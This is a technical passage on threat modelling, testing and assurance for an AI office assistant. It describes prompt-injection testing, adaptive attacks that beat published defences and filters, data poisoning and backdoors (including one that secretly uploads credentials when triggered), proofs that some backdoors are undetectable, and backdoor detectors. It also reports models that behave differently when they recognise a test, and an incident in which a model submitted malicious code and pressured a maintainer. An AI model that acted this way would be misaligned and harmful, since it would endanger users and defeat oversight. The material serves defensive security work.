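A reviewer who knows ordinary software may not know what to ask about a training set. Reviewers can draw questions from the analysis by McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components. Three concern data: the raw data, the process of assembling it and the finished datasets. Two more are the learning algorithm and the evaluation of the trained model. The other four belong to the system in use: the inputs, the model, the program that runs it and the outputs.

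A team matches the parts of its own system to these components, as McGraw and colleagues do for Google's translation system, and considers the risks listed under each. The 78 risks include accidental design flaws as well as attacks. Each has an identifier that a team can use in a trace link. For example, "data:2:transfer" includes the risk that a pre-trained model is a Trojan with hidden behaviour, which corresponds to T2. T3 falls under "raw:1:data confidentiality". RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has tables of design-stage controls, with the OWASP and BIML threats that each one mitigates.

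The list is awkward to use as a checklist. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* points out that some risks overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage. The list also mixes what attackers do, what can go wrong and the consequences. The post describes the work as more useful as an analysis than as a tool for analysing other systems, and notes that BIML did not apply the analysis to data flows. This matters for T1, where the danger comes from the path between a stranger's email and the mail tool. A team should trace its data flows first, then use BIML's list to find risks in the components.

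In 2024, BIML adapted the analysis to large language models and identified 81 risks. Gary McGraw told Duo that four of the nine components had ended up in a "black box", because the model's vendor had already chosen the training set, how to divide it and how to decide when training was finished. In a talk, McGraw discusses 23 risks in these black-box models and calls for regulating them. The office assistant's owner can review its own tuning data and mail gate, but it can review the supplier's work only through the documents that R3 requires.

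BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmark scores cannot fill such gaps. It cites UC Berkeley research in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents gave near-perfect scores to systems that had not completed a single task. BIML recommends good assurance processes instead. But a company can also conduct reviews superficially, so someone has to check their quality.

### Grading architecture reviews

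OWASP SAMM's *Architecture Assessment* grades an organisation's reviews on three levels:

| Level | Reviewing against requirements | Reviewing against threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional checks for basic mechanisms such as authentication and logging | Occasional checks for typical threats |
| 2 | A systematic check of every interface against the listed requirements | A systematic check of each threat that the organisation has identified |
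| 3 | A review, at least once a year, of how well the controls work | Use of recurring findings to improve the standard designs that teams reuse |

At Level 1, a reviewer can work from general knowledge of common attacks, so tracing a company's own threats becomes necessary only at Level 2. Even a high score doesn't show that the company has reviewed a particular system, such as the office assistant, because the best answer to each SAMM question is that the company carries out the activity for "most or all" of its applications.

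SAMM does not explicitly mention AI, and its team tells organisations to find detailed AI controls elsewhere. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment adapts SAMM to AI systems. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* dates the assessment's release to August 2025. According to Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*, the assessment has eight domains with three levels each, and architecture review belongs to the Verification domain.

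As SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains, an organisation reaches a level in a practice by answering yes to every question up to that level. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus, as in "1+". A lightweight assessment relies on interviews and documents, while a detailed one adds audit activities to rule out "paper compliance". For architecture review, an auditor could pick a threat from the mapping document and try to find its countermeasure in the running system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reported that OWASP has introduced a separate maturity framework for AI agents.

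### Review entries for the office assistant

The office assistant's team can now fill in the design and implementation columns of its matrix:

| Threat | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A filter checks incoming email for hidden instructions (R1). All messages from the assistant to outsiders go through the approval gate (R2). | No email or attachment bypasses the filter. Only the gate can log in to the mail server. Reviewers found that the chat window loaded outside images and logged a defect, and the developers turned the images off. |
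| T2 | The approval gate does not rely on the model (R2). The installer checks the supplier's signature, and the company collects the supplier's records (R3). | The installer stops if the signature does not match. The records cover the data sources and everyone with access, but reviewers cannot confirm that they are true. |
| T3 | Medical files stay out of the tuning data, and the model does not learn from conversations after release (R4). | The tuning dataset contains no medical files, and the training settings match the approved ones. Nobody can link R4 to a part of the model. |

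### Deriving tests from the architecture

The diagrams from a design review can also suggest tests. In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture*, Jafari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had language models propose abstract penetration tests, which describe attacks on a design without the exact commands a tester would use. Each test specifies the threat, the type of weakness, the security property at stake, the component where the attacker gets in and the component the attacker is after. Naming the components gives each test a trace link to the design.

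The researchers used text descriptions of a factory maintenance system, a bank and a power grid. For each system, they asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro to write one test for each of five access-control weaknesses, for a total of 15 tests per run. The prompts included zero, one or several example tests. A test counted as correct if it followed the required format, referred only to components in the description and addressed the right weakness. It counted as useful if it gave an architect or a tester reasonable guidance.

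| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: useful | Gemini-3-Pro: correct | Gemini-3-Pro: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| One | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Several | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The paper's headline figures of 86% correct and 93% useful come from the best run. Across all six runs, 60 of the 90 tests were correct (67%) and 70 were useful (78%). Gemini-3-Pro gave the best result when the prompt had one example and the worst when it had several, so a team could not assume that a more detailed prompt would help.

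One of the better tests concerned the factory, where a technician may read a machine's logs only after the machine has failed. It covered the possibility that the system might check the technician's role but not the machine's state. A tester could try to read the logs while the machine was running normally. A worse test referred to "unchecked execution of sensitive operations" without specifying any operation. Other tests listed the wrong security property, the wrong component or a made-up component, although the prompt forbade invented names.

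A program could catch invented components by checking their names against the diagram, but a person has to notice when a test names the wrong real component. Even the paper's model example is unclear, because its target is "ProductionStorageComponent" and the published description has both a "ProductionDataStorage" and a "ProductStorage".

Practitioners who took part in the study provided the scores. They also used assessments by GPT-5.2, one of the two models under evaluation, though they reviewed these by hand. None of the three systems is described as having a machine-learning component, so the results may not carry over to a system like the office assistant.

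An abstract test for T1 would have incoming email as its entry point, the confidential files as its target, and confidentiality as the property under threat. A tester would still have to write the malicious emails and decide how many to send.

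## Testing whether a requirement holds

The office assistant's team now turns the abstract test for T1 into a runnable test of R1. Under R1, an attacker who knows the defences can send up to 100 emails, and at most 1 in 100 such campaigns may lead to an attempt to send out confidential material. The team has to produce the attacks, build an environment to run them in and decide how many runs it needs. It also needs a test oracle (the rule, program or person that decides whether a test passed), a pass rule and a stored result.

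### From a requirement to a test

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, describes a nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. Testers start with known attacks from a public collection or a testing tool and adapt them to the system. For the office assistant, they write emails that ask for particular confidential files and refer to tools the assistant has. They then vary the wording and formatting, because a filter may recognise only the original version. Under R1 the attacker also revises each email based on the last, so the team cannot write all the inputs in advance. It has to store the program or instructions that generate them, along with every email sent.

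The test environment should have the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. OWASP also advises testers to send attacks along the route that real untrusted data takes. Pasting a malicious email straight into the model bypasses the filter that employees' email goes through. The team's test copy has invented confidential files, each containing a unique string, and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. The copy should look like a real office because some models detect tests and may behave differently in them.

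*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of such an environment. Each test case has four parts: commands that set up the files, a script of user messages, a plan for where the malicious content appears, and the risk under test. The software starts a fresh container, an isolated software environment, for every case so that one attack cannot affect the next. When the agent calls a tool named in the plan, the software replaces the tool's normal output with the malicious content. It records every message, tool call and result. For R1, the team would start a fresh container for each campaign, not each email, because an early email might plant something that a later one uses.

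The team also has to test the assistant with ordinary email, because an assistant that ignored every message would pass R1 and be useless. Ma and colleagues ran 742 harmless cases for this reason. The agent with the lowest attack success rate, which used GPT-5.4, completed 85.0% of the harmless tasks. Another agent that resisted attacks nearly as well completed 94.6%.

The team should set the pass rule before it sees any results. Under OWASP's looser procedure, a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and a successful attack can still count as a pass if an alert would bring a fast enough response. This combines deciding whether the requirement holds with deciding whether the company can tolerate the result. It is clearer to record a failure of R1 as a failure and let a named person decide whether to accept the residual risk.

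| Part of the test | Choice for R1 |
|---|---|
| Attack inputs | Campaigns of up to 100 emails, from an attacker who has read the filter's design and revises each email in the light of the last |
| Environment | A copy of the live system with invented files and a mail server that delivers nothing |
| Runs | 299 automated campaigns, and 20 by people |
| Test oracle | A program and a language model check every attempt to send something outside, and a person checks every alarm |
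| Pass rule | No campaign contains a confirmed attempt to send out confidential material |
| Stored result | Versions of the requirement, model, filter and oracle; every email and tool call; all verdicts and corrections |

With this record, someone else could repeat the test or dispute a verdict. OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack succeeds, because a single pass or fail is weak evidence about a system with random behaviour. It also tells them to list untested kinds of threat as findings.

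### How many campaigns are enough?

Suppose the assistant fails in a share *p* of campaigns. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants the chance of all *n* campaigns passing to be at most 5% if *p* is 1% or more. It needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 campaigns. For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the tolerated rate gives a good approximation.

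| Independent campaigns, none of which fails | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To pass the test reliably, a system has to fail much less often than the requirement allows. An assistant that fails in 1 campaign in 200, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 campaigns without a failure. Even an assistant that fails in 1 campaign in 1,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

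The team could run 473 campaigns and allow one failure, but it has to choose that plan at the start. If it planned 299, saw one failure and then ran another 174, the assistant would get a second chance to pass, and an assistant exactly at the 1% limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Testing single emails instead of whole campaigns takes almost as many emails and leaves out what the attacker learns during a campaign. If each email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. To keep the chance for the whole campaign at 1%, each email could succeed only about once in 10,000 attempts. Showing that would take roughly 29,800 emails without a success, compared with up to 29,900 emails in the 299 campaigns.

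These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. If a program produces all 299 campaigns by rewording ten basic emails, and the basic email determines whether an attack works, the team has only ten trials and a limit of 26%. The limits don't cover attacks that the program would never write, however many campaigns the team runs.

Repeating the same attack measures how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Ma and colleagues ran each of their 1,512 attack cases three times on eleven agents. Averaged over the agents, 47.4% of the cases that used methods designed for agents succeeded at least once, but only 21.8% succeeded all three times. By their figures, a single run would have exposed about 34% of these cases on average, missing more than a quarter of those that three runs exposed. Repeats do not add new attacks, so the team can't count three runs of one campaign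 as three campaigns.

Results on the same cases also varied greatly by model. The share of cases that succeeded at least once ranged from 15.2% with GPT-5.4 to 77.7% with Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model. A test result for R1 therefore applies only to the model version in the record.

### When the oracle is wrong

The oracle for R1 has to examine what the assistant does, because its replies can be misleading. In one of the *ASEval* cases, the user introduced parts of a program over several turns and then asked the agent to run it. Ten of the eleven agents did so, and the program sent passwords and keys to an outside server. The reply was only "Diagnostics submitted", so anyone judging the reply alone would have recorded a pass.

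A simple program can search every outgoing message for the unique strings in the confidential files. It will catch a copied file but could miss a summary or a translation. A language model can compare meanings, but it will get some cases wrong.

Ma and colleagues used the model Claude Opus 4.5 as their oracle and checked its verdicts against those of a person who labelled 200 recorded runs without seeing them. The oracle caught 48 of the 50 real failures, a recall of 96.0%, and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 150 runs, a rate of 3.3%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90.6%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.2%. The same model had also planned the attacks, which makes the comparison with a human more important.

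Both kinds of error affect the measured failure rate. If the true rate is *r*, the measured rate will be about 0.96*r* + 0.033(1 − *r*). When the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 4.3%, and fewer than one in four of the oracle's alarms are genuine. The F1 score does not reflect this, because a quarter of the runs in the sample were real failures, whereas failures in a test of R1 should be rare.

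Under a pass rule that allows no failures, false alarms alone would make the assistant fail. An oracle with these error rates would raise about ten false alarms in 299 campaigns even if the assistant never leaked anything. If the oracle judged each email separately, about 97% of harmless 100-email campaigns would contain at least one false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the team uses ordinary code to pick out the attempts to send something outside, and the language model judges only those. A person then reads every run that the model flags.

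Missed failures are harder to deal with because they raise no alarm. If the oracle misses 4% of them, the team needs 311 clean campaigns instead of 299 to support the same 1% limit. The 4% estimate is uncertain because it comes from two misses in fifty. That sample is also consistent with a miss rate of 12%, which would require 339 campaigns. The team can improve the estimate by planting known leaks among the recorded runs and counting how many the oracle finds.

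### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

A team can take some of its tests from OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (version 1, published 26 November 2025), a catalogue of repeatable test cases. The guide begins with threat modelling, including a chapter that maps threats to parts of a system's architecture. It then arranges the tests in four layers. The guide's files in OWASP's public repository contain 32 tests, although a page on skills.cat gives the total as 44. The last column shows where the office assistant's threats fit.

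| Layer | Test cases | Cases relevant to the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, AITG-APP-02 (T1); sensitive data leaks, AITG-APP-03 (T3) |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training sets, AITG-MOD-03 (T2); membership inference, AITG-MOD-04 (T3); inversion attacks, AITG-MOD-05 (T3) |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, AITG-INF-01 (T2) |
| Data | 5 | Training data exposure, AITG-DAT-01 (T3) |

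A threat can belong to more than one layer. T3 has relevant cases in three layers, so passing the application's data-leak test would leave much of T3 untested. Poisoned training sets are under the model layer and poisoned fine-tuning is under infrastructure, so a team that searched only one of those layers would miss the other form of poisoning.

For example, T1 is an attack through the assistant's incoming email, which leads the team to the application layer and the test case AITG-APP-02. That test case applies to any system that reads untrusted material, so it does not include the 100 emails or the 1-in-100 limit, which come from R1. The team therefore writes its own test with its own identifier, links it to R1 and records AITG-APP-02 as its origin. The team takes the practical steps from the AI Exchange procedure. If the team linked T1 directly to AITG-APP-02, the matrix would show that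 someone had tested for prompt injection but not whether R1 held.

R2, which requires an employee's approval for outside messages, needs a separate test. OWASP recommends testing the checks on tool calls without the language model, by sending calls directly to the component that enforces them. The team does this by replacing the model with a program that tries to send forbidden messages by every route on the data-flow diagram. Because the approval gate is ordinary code, a few well-chosen calls for each route are enough.

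Some of the 32 test cases in OWASP's guide, such as those for hallucinations and biased content, involve no attacker, because OWASP intends the guide to cover trustworthiness in general. Running all 32 would therefore not show a security team how much of its threat list it had tested.

### What test sets leave out

Many teams rely on a benchmark, a published set of test cases. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what benchmarks for agent safety omit. Nobody can list every unsafe thing an agent might do, so they asked how often an agent would still fail if its developers had fixed everything the benchmark exposed.

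The researchers had a language model read each benchmark case and write a short rule that would prevent the failure. They reduced these rules to a compact set that made the agent safe on the benchmark. They also generated new cases, starting with sequences of tool calls that could go wrong and then adding realistic users and requests. They gave the agent the rules one at a time and removed each new case as soon as a judge, also a language model, found the agent's behaviour safe. Their "uncovered rate" was the share of new cases that remained unsafe after the last rule.

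The audit used 500 new cases in each of 12 environments, four from each of three benchmarks. In the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered rate was 56.4% for an agent using GPT-4o-mini, 52.2% for Claude-3.5-haiku and 27.8% for Llama-3.1-8b. When the researchers asked a language model directly for unsafe cases, the rate for GPT-4o-mini was 31.8%, so planning the tool calls first found more failures.

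Chen and colleagues summarise their result by saying that agent benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered, but no single percentage describes how incomplete the benchmarks are. Across the 36 combinations of environment and model, the uncovered share averages about 31% and ranges from 5.6% to 78.0%. It is below 20% in 17 of the 36.

The uncovered rate also depends on how well the agent applies the rules. GPT-5's rate was only 9.8% in the same email environment, so much of GPT-4o-mini's 56.4% must reflect the weaker model's failure to follow the rules or extend them to new situations. The rate also depends on the oracle. When GPT-4.1 replaced the original judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. The method may also understate the gap, because an agent whose behaviour varies randomly between runs gets another chance to look safe each time the researchers add a rule.

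In most of the new cases, the agent mishandles an ordinary or ambiguous request from the user, and there is no deliberate attacker. In one example, an agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email thread. An attacker could exploit that mistake, so it belongs on the threat list of any assistant that handles invoices. For the office assistant, the audit is most useful for finding threats missing from its list. The team could turn its own tests into rules, generate new cases and read the ones that still fail.

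### Attackers who adapt

Developers can also build a defence that stops the attacks in a fixed test set and little else. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised in response to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

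The researchers used four kinds of attack. Three were automated: one used the model's internal calculations, one used reinforcement learning, and one repeatedly changed an attack and kept the most promising versions. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 people. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

Two of the defences change the text given to the model, either by marking which parts to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive search raised the attack success rate against it from 2% to 96%.

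The results for filters are the most relevant to the office assistant, which uses one to look for hidden instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, so the team has a good reason to keep its filter, but that usefulness is not a good reason to expect the filter to satisfy R1.

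In one case, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its full design. R1 assumes an attacker who knows the defences, so a test that kept the filter's design secret from the testers would be too easy to pass.

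These percentages can't be used to predict how the office assistant would perform. The automated attacker in these tests could refine an attack over many attempts with ample computing power, so the rates are more comparable to results from R1's campaigns than from single emails. When attacking the filters, it could also see how confident each filter was that the text was malicious. An outsider who emails the office assistant might see a reply at most, and R1 stops the campaign after 100 emails. Both differences favour the assistant, but finding out by how much would require running the campaigns.

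People were better attackers than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, although one success among hundreds of people was enough to count. The result is still a good reason for the team to include campaigns by people. Twenty such campaigns are too few to support R1's limit, since twenty without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 14%, but they may reveal attacks that the program would never write.

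Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand. Automated judges are models themselves, and a text that gets past the defence may also mislead the judge or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The judge's error rate can therefore be higher under adaptive attacks than on ordinary samples.

Later work supports the case against fixed tests. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds, adapting to each response. The agent keeps no memory between rounds, much like an assistant that reads each email separately. When only the attacker's first turn was counted, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. A test that sent one message per scenario would have found almost no successful attacks, but the attacker in R1 has 99 more attempts.

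Newer defences have not yet removed the problem. Ma and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf guard models, which watch an agent's activity and flag unsafe turns. Across two agents, the guards detected between 2.7% and 17.8% of the harmful runs. Agents using some newer language models resisted attacks better. Against the agent using GPT-5.4, only 4.2% of the test cases built from older attack methods succeeded in any of their three runs. But nobody revised these attacks after seeing how that agent responded, and adaptive attacks have overturned results like this before.

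One way to strengthen a defence is to generate new attacks against the model throughout its training. Nasr and colleagues note that this has made image classifiers more robust, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. For the office assistant, the approval gate is a safer choice because it works the same way whether or not the model recognises an attack.

### Test entries for the office assistant

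The team can now fill in the test column. The results are invented, like the assistant.

| Threat | Test |
|---|---|
| T1 | **R1: fail.** The assistant resisted all 300 emails in a fixed set of known attacks. In the adaptive test, people confirmed attempts to send out confidential material in 2 of 299 automated campaigns and 5 of 20 human ones. **R2: pass.** The gate held every forbidden message, including those from the failed R1 campaigns. |
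| T2 | **R2: pass**, with a program in place of the model. **R3: pass** for the signature check, because the installer rejected a model file after testers changed one byte. No test searched for a backdoor, which the team records as a finding. |
| T3 | **R4: pass** for the questions asked. Testers put 10,000 questions to the assistant and to a copy tuned without 2,995 randomly chosen records. They confirmed no leak from those records. |

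The team can apply its result for R4 to the tuning records it did not check, because the records it did check were chosen at random. The result does not extend to questions the testers did not ask, because they chose the questions themselves and a better one might still produce a leak.

The fixed set alone would have suggested that the filter was enough against T1. If the developers now use the seven successful campaigns to improve the filter, those campaigns become a fixed set too, and the team will need new ones to test R1 again. Until R1 passes, the company depends on the gate and on employees reading each message before they approve it.

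## Threats that no available test can reach

The office assistant's test column still has gaps. No test has searched for the backdoor in T2, and the pass for T3 covers only the questions the testers asked. More time and money would narrow some gaps, but others would remain because of how the attack works or where it happens. The team records the cause of each gap because the remedy depends on it.

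| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The trigger is unknown | A purchased model misbehaves when it reads a phrase that only the attacker knows (T2). |
| The tester lacks access | A company rents a model over the internet, and the backdoor scanner it wants to use needs the model's files. |
| No oracle exists | A backdoor makes an assistant slightly favour one contractor in its recommendations, and nobody can say which recommendation would have been correct. |
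| The test setting differs from use | A model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. |
| The attack lies outside the system boundary | A criminal bribes an engineer at the model's supplier. |
| A realistic test would harm others | To learn whether an agent would attack a stranger's software, testers would have to give it the chance. |

Several of these causes apply to T2. The company doesn't know the trigger, cannot inspect the supplier's training, and might not recognise the misbehaviour if it saw it.

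Removing one reason a threat cannot be tested can make another worse. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Running the test on a sealed copy of the internet would have protected the maintainer but given the model more signs that it was in a test.

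### How little poison a backdoor needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's parameters or by poisoning its training data. Poisoning needs less access because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

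The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more than the smallest, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so someone who read a sample of the data would probably miss them. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, about 1 in 620,000 would be poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing one.

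Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The office assistant's tuning might similarly weaken a backdoor, but the team cannot measure this without knowing the trigger.

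In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor much closer to T2. They tuned small Qwen models to act as coding agents. When the system date was in 2026, the agents ran the command the user wanted and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. At the standard setting, this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and no reply mentioned the upload. Four safety and factuality benchmarks could not reliably separate the poisoned models from models tuned on the same conversations without the poison. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and these models misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

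This backdoor needed more poisoned examples than the gibberish one did. Across 161 training runs, it never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it began to succeed often at about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor but made it harder to notice. When clean examples at least matched the poisoned ones in number, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, so an ordinary test could catch a model whose attacker used too few clean examples.

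### What the impossibility proofs cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that makes tiny changes to an application so that the classifier approves it.

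One of their proofs applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer only when the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. A person with the model's files might still notice the checker.

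Another proof covers testers who can read every parameter and all the training data, but only for much simpler models. These have one hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes. One version computes

h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, training sets only the weights wᵢ, and sgn gives the sign of the total, which is the model's answer. The attacker trains the model honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses each cosine's sign, so the answer flips. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A similar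 construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks and to testers with unlimited computing power, who could do only slightly better than guessing. The first layer must still consist of fixed random numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the cosine construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the key holder's.

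None of these proofs shows that a backdoor in today's language models is undetectable to someone who has the model's files. But the proof about signatures gives the office assistant's team good reason not to treat any number of test emails as conclusive evidence that its model has no backdoor.

Attackers who can only poison data have fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from such examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and get a detector of similar accuracy. So the attacker cannot teach the model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but could not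 be reconstructed by the defender.

This does little for T2 before an attack, because the company has no examples of triggered inputs. It might help after an attack if the logs contain enough such inputs. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters or choose the random numbers used in training. T2 includes anyone with access to the model before the purchase, including a supplier's engineer who could do both.

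### Detectors that narrow the gap

Guessing a trigger is usually infeasible. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 3,800 years. Several methods published in 2026 avoid this search.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits what models memorise. A backdoored model may repeat fragments of its poisoning data, including the trigger, when a tester prompts it with the formatting markers that normally structure a chat. The scanner ranks these fragments by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. It doesn't always need the whole trigger, because a single token activated some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of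 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the parameters of a trusted base model from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. It then compares the scores with those of several clean models tuned from the same base, because all tuning amplifies some tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

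In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) also compare a suspect model with its base and translate the differences into words. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. A high rank may therefore mean merely that the model learned to read a phrase, so a tester still has to check whether the phrase activates anything.

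Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues sample the suspect model's output at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and wait for the malicious action to appear without its trigger.

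| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 backdoored models found, no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Works best when the backdoor always produces the same output |
| Khilar | The files, the base model and about five clean tuned models | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Found none of eight backdoors whose attacker had trained against the method |
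| Petrowitsch and colleagues, best method | The files and the base model | A word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Rearranging the model's internal units hides the backdoor, and the scoring uses a word known in advance |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's internal activity and a clean reference model | Ranking scores of 0.30 to 0.80 on eight backdoored models, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.02 | Finds prompts near the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such prompts for the test set |
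| Pallakonda and colleagues, high temperature | The files and a way to recognise the malicious action | The action appeared on 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, and never in 12,000 trials of a clean model | Tested on one malicious command, whose text the researchers knew |

The office assistant's team has the model's files, so it can run a scanner like Microsoft's. Suppose the team initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100. If the scanner catches 36 in 41 backdoored models and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. This is useful evidence, but the calculation applies only to backdoors like those in the study. If an attacker had trained the model to pass the scanner, the backdoor would escape detection much more often. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5%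 chance of flagging none of 13 clean models.

The company may be unable to use methods that subtract a base model. If the supplier trained its model from scratch, there is no trusted earlier version to subtract. Comparing the office assistant with the purchased model would show only what the company's own tuning changed, and the backdoor in T2 was there before the tuning.

### Measured and guaranteed privacy leakage

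Tests can reach part of T3. A privacy attack, such as asking the assistant for a customer's details, gives a lower bound on leakage, because the model leaks at least what the attack extracts, but a better attack may extract more. The team's test of R4 found no leaks, so the lower bound from that test is zero.

Differential privacy gives an upper bound. It is a property of the training procedure, and it puts a number on the comparison behind R4, between a model trained with a record and one trained without it. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε:

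P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it),

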